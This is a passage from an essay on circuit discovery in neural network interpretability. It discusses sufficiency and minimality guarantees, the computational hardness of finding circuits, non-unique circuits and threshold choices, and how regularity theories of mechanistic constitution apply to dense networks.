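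Guaranteeing sufficiency over a wider range takes more time and also produces larger circuits. When ε for the digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 units. A circuit that large is sufficient mainly because it includes almost the whole network.

### What the replacement values leave in place

The contrast was similar for the second guarantee. Between 38 and 58 per cent of the circuits found with zeros as replacement values met it, as did between 33 and 63 per cent of those found with average values. These figures exclude circuits for which the verifier timed out, which happened in 31 per cent of cases for the photographs. The proved circuits were about the same size as the others, except for the digits, where they were smaller (17.0 units, against 20.0 with zeros and 19.2 with averages).

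A stricter requirement yields a smaller circuit, probably because the replacement values come from pictures almost identical to the original, so the "ablated" units still carry most of the information about it. The circuit has to be sufficient only while the rest of the network behaves nearly as usual. The average circuit grew from 11.3 units with ε at 0.005 to 23.2 with ε at 0.05.

This makes the claim weaker than it sounds. If B in the alarm can only be replaced with a value close to "on", then A is sufficient for the response by itself. In one run with both guarantees, Hadad and colleagues got a circuit with no components, because the output stayed within the tolerance whatever they removed, and they excluded this case from their results. An alarm with a backup that never fails had the same problem.

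### Grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, and illustrate them with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units:

- v₁ copies x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ are both on when exactly one of the inputs is on.
- v₆ is always off.

The output is on when an odd number of units are on. Since v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅, the output always equals x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it gives the same output as the full network for all four input combinations when the units outside the circuit are set to 0.

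| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular unit breaks the circuit | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single unit breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any unit or group of units breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer units | v₁ |

(For the lowest grade, Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ and say that this circuit meets no stricter standard. But removing any one of the five changes the output for some input, so it is in fact locally minimal.)

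A minimal sufficient condition has to be subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is sufficient. For ordinary conditions, it is enough to check that no single factor can be dropped, because a sufficient condition stays sufficient when factors are added. But adding units to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The unit v₁ alone is a faithful circuit, but v₁ with v₂ is not, because v₃ is no longer there to cancel v₂'s effect. Deleting one unit at a time can therefore stop at v₁, v₂ and v₃, even though v₂ and v₃ could be deleted together.

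Hadad and colleagues call a standard of faithfulness monotonic if enlarging a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They prove that with a monotonic standard, one pass of deletion always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. They also prove that requiring both of their guarantees gives a monotonic standard if two conditions hold. First, the range of pictures that supplies the replacement values must include the range of inputs. Second, if one picture produces some pattern of activity in one group of units, and another produces some pattern in a different group, a third picture in the range must produce both patterns together.

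The second condition fails in the six-unit network, where v₂ is never on while v₃ is off. It probably fails in trained networks too, because their units usually share inputs. The proofs of subset-minimality depend on this condition, but the proofs of faithfulness don't.

Hadad and colleagues search for the smallest circuits using "blocking sets", groups of components whose removal makes the whole network unfaithful. If the standard of faithfulness is monotonic, a smallest set containing at least one member of every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit, just as a sufficient reason contains at least one member of every contrastive explanation. Finding every blocking set takes too long, so for the digit network they looked only for sets of up to three units, which gives a lower limit on the size of a faithful circuit. In some cases ordinary deletion had already found a circuit of that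 size. Even with this restriction, each picture required thousands of calls to the verifier.

### How hard it is to find a small circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies what any method for finding circuits could achieve in the worst case. It considers multi-layer perceptrons, in which each layer passes its activations to the next, and treats every unit as a possible member of the circuit.

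Many versions of the search for a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces a network's output for a single input are NP-hard, even when the network is shallow. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, because it only has to be run once. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximate solution, including methods that would always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest circuit. If the circuit has to reproduce the network's output for every possible input, even checking a proposal can be hard.

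A quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find than a locally minimal one. One can arrange the units in a fixed order and remove the first half, then remove more if the circuit is still faithful and fewer if it isn't. Repeating this leads to a circuit with one unit that is known to be indispensable to it. For a network of 31 units, the search takes about five checks, compared with 31 for a single pass of deletion and up to 496 for repeated passes that guarantee local minimality. However, the resulting circuit may include any number of idle units, so it wouldn't satisfy a regularity theorist.

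Adolfi and colleagues also define a necessary circuit, which contains the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. This criterion is nearly the opposite of the one used in regularity theories. In state 1 of the alarm, the minimal circuits {C} and {A, B} share no parts, so the necessary circuit is empty, while all three parts are relevant under a regularity theory. The necessary circuit contains the parts that nothing can replace. Ablating them is useful for disabling a behaviour, but the necessary circuit can omit every part that produces the behaviour.

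### More than one circuit

Researchers often find different circuits for the same behaviour. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the circuit depends on how researchers do the analysis, and this may be the greatest challenge in finding circuits. The task used for the search also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on versions of a task other than the one used to find them. In one comparison of versions that differ in complexity, the scores depend more on the version used to find the circuit than on the one used to test it.

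The six-unit network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and each pair of one unit from {v₂, v₃} with one from {v₄, v₅}. All five give the right output for every possible input, so more data on inputs and outputs would not rule any of them out. But v₁ passes x₂ on, while each pair compares x₁ with a signal for whether the inputs differ. So faithfulness and minimality together do not determine where the computation takes place or what it is.

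The alarm's parts vary independently, so requiring faithfulness in all sixteen states left only one minimal circuit. The six units don't vary independently, because two inputs drive them all. Harbecke's rule of independent instantiability doesn't help here, because v₂ and v₃ always match due to a common cause, without acting on each other.

A regularity theorist can accept all five circuits, since the definition allows alternatives. However, all five are present on every run and the output depends on their units together, whereas in the alarm example A and B sometimes produce the response without C. Ablating only v₂ changes the output for some inputs, and so does ablating only v₃, but ablating both changes nothing because their effects cancel. One can reasonably say either that both units contribute or that neither does, and it isn't clear which answer a theory of constitution should give.

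### A part that always shifts the sum

Suppose an engineer builds the alarm as a single artificial unit. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit fires when

a + b + 2c + 0.1d ≥ 2

| Parts on, apart from D | Sum with D off | Sum with D on | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.1 | no |
| only A or only B | 1 | 1.1 | no |
| A and B, or only C | 2 | 2.1 | yes |
| C and one of A and B | 3 | 3.1 | yes |
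| A, B and C | 4 | 4.1 | yes |

The unit fires in exactly the states where the original alarm responds, so its minimal theory is still (A ∧ B) ∨ C. But D is now connected to the unit and adds 0.1 to the sum whenever it is on, although this never moves the sum across the threshold.

Whether D is a constituent depends on how we describe what the device does, even though the device itself stays the same. D is not a constituent if the phenomenon is the unit's firing. But if the phenomenon is the sum reaching 2.05, the minimal sufficient conditions are A ∧ C, B ∧ C, C ∧ D and A ∧ B ∧ D. None of the four is superfluous, and D belongs to two of them, so D is a constituent.

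An experimenter who switches D on and off will also find that it affects the sum but never the firing, so this weakness isn't specific to regularity theories. But she can study the sum directly and report that D adds 0.1. A regularity theorist first has to use a threshold to turn the sum into something that either occurs or doesn't, and the choice of threshold decides whether D counts as a constituent. Treating each exact value of the sum as a separate phenomenon would avoid that choice, but it would make every input with a nonzero weight a constituent.

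A small input can also be decisive when combined with others. Suppose the unit has ten inputs like D, each with a weight of 0.1. If A and all ten are on, the sum is 2 and the unit fires, but it would not fire if any one of them were off. Each of the ten is then a constituent of the firing, even though D's weight has not changed. Units in densely connected networks receive many such small inputs, so one can't dismiss an input just because it is too weak to matter by itself.

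The tolerance δ plays the part of the threshold in Hadad and colleagues' experiments. If an output may differ by 0.1, one can delete D from a circuit for the sum, but if it may differ by only 0.05, one can't. For the digit network, raising δ from 0.5 to 3 reduced the average circuit from 22.0 units to 12.3. The choice of output made an even larger difference:

| What the circuit had to preserve | Average size (of 31 units) |
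|---|---|
| half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up | 12.0 |
| the score for the correct digit, within 2 | 15.8 |
| the scores for all ten digits, within 4 | 28.1 |

"How the network recognizes a seven" could refer to any of these. As with long-term potentiation, a researcher has to specify which one before asking which units are constituents.

### How well regularity theories suit dense networks

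Redundancy is the best reason to use regularity theories here. As with the three glutamate receptors, an experimenter who tests heads one at a time can miss all of those that do the same job. Regularity theories concern sets of parts, which gives the experimenter a reason to test heads in combination. They also explain why a faithful circuit can be incomplete, since a circuit needs only one of the alternatives to be faithful. AND gates fit these theories equally well, because a head can be essential to a set even if it can do nothing alone.

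Networks also satisfy the theory's assumptions better than brains do, for the same reasons that classifiers do. If a network is small enough, researchers can prove that a set of units is sufficient throughout a range of inputs, which no one can do for receptors in a rat.

Graded activations are a serious problem because most of the effect in GPT-2 small comes from ADDER gates. Researchers can, as Hadad and colleagues do, set a tolerance and treat "close enough" as an outcome that either occurs or doesn't. This defines a constituent precisely for that tolerance, but it discards the size of each unit's contribution, which researchers often want to know.

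The number of minimal sets is a practical problem. The device with twenty relays already had 184,756 of them, and a network of only 31 units has about 2.1 billion subsets. The definition remains clear, but nobody can write down a complete minimal theory for a large network. Researchers will usually have one faithful circuit and no idea how many others there are. If they have shown that the circuit is subset-minimal, they can claim that its units are constituents, but they still can't rule out the remaining units.

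The dependence among units is a more serious problem for the theory itself. Difference tests require cases in which one part changes while the others stay the same, and ordinary inputs may never provide them. Ablation can create these cases, but it also creates combinations of activity that no input would produce, and some of these may make a network behave in ways unrelated to how it normally works. Taking replacement values from real inputs makes each group of activations realistic, but the groups can still form a combination that never occurs.

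Mutual manipulability has the same difficulty with unrealistic combinations, since it relies on the same ablations. It handles graded contributions better than regularity theories do, because measuring each unit's effect is more informative than listing minimal sets when a behaviour is mostly the sum of many small effects. But it handles redundancy worse, because measuring units separately misses the organization that minimal sets show when a behaviour has backups and indispensable partners. GPT-2 small has both kinds of structure within a single task.

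### Testing sufficiency without interventions

Without ablation, a regularity theorist can record a network's activations on many inputs and look for patterns. These records can refute a claim that a set of units is sufficient, by showing the units active in the specified way without the output occurring, but they can't establish that the units do anything. If the six-unit network had a seventh unit that copied x₂ and had no outgoing connections, its recorded activations would match the output perfectly, just as v₁'s do. The unit would be a by-product, like the calculator's warmth, and recording more inputs would never reveal this because the table already contains all four possible input combinations.

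Reading the weights is enough to see that the seventh unit has no connection to the output. As with classifiers, the weights determine what would happen in states that never occur. Without switching anything off, we can tell from the threshold unit's formula that A and B are sufficient for firing, because their weights add up to 2 and no other input can lower the sum.

Hadad and colleagues' proofs are a larger version of this calculation. A circuit is faithful if the output would stay nearly the same with the rest of the network replaced, so the proofs establish a claim about ablation. The verifier calculates the result of infinitely many interventions, which lets researchers test the claim without carrying any of them out. But they still have to describe an intervention to state the claim. This makes it hard to defend a regularity theory of circuits that relies only on what actually happens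 in the network.

The method is also limited to networks that verifiers can handle. Hadad and colleagues write that these include some networks with a million parameters, but that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models, remain a major challenge. For language models, researchers still have to run the ablations on sampled inputs and hope that those inputs are representative.
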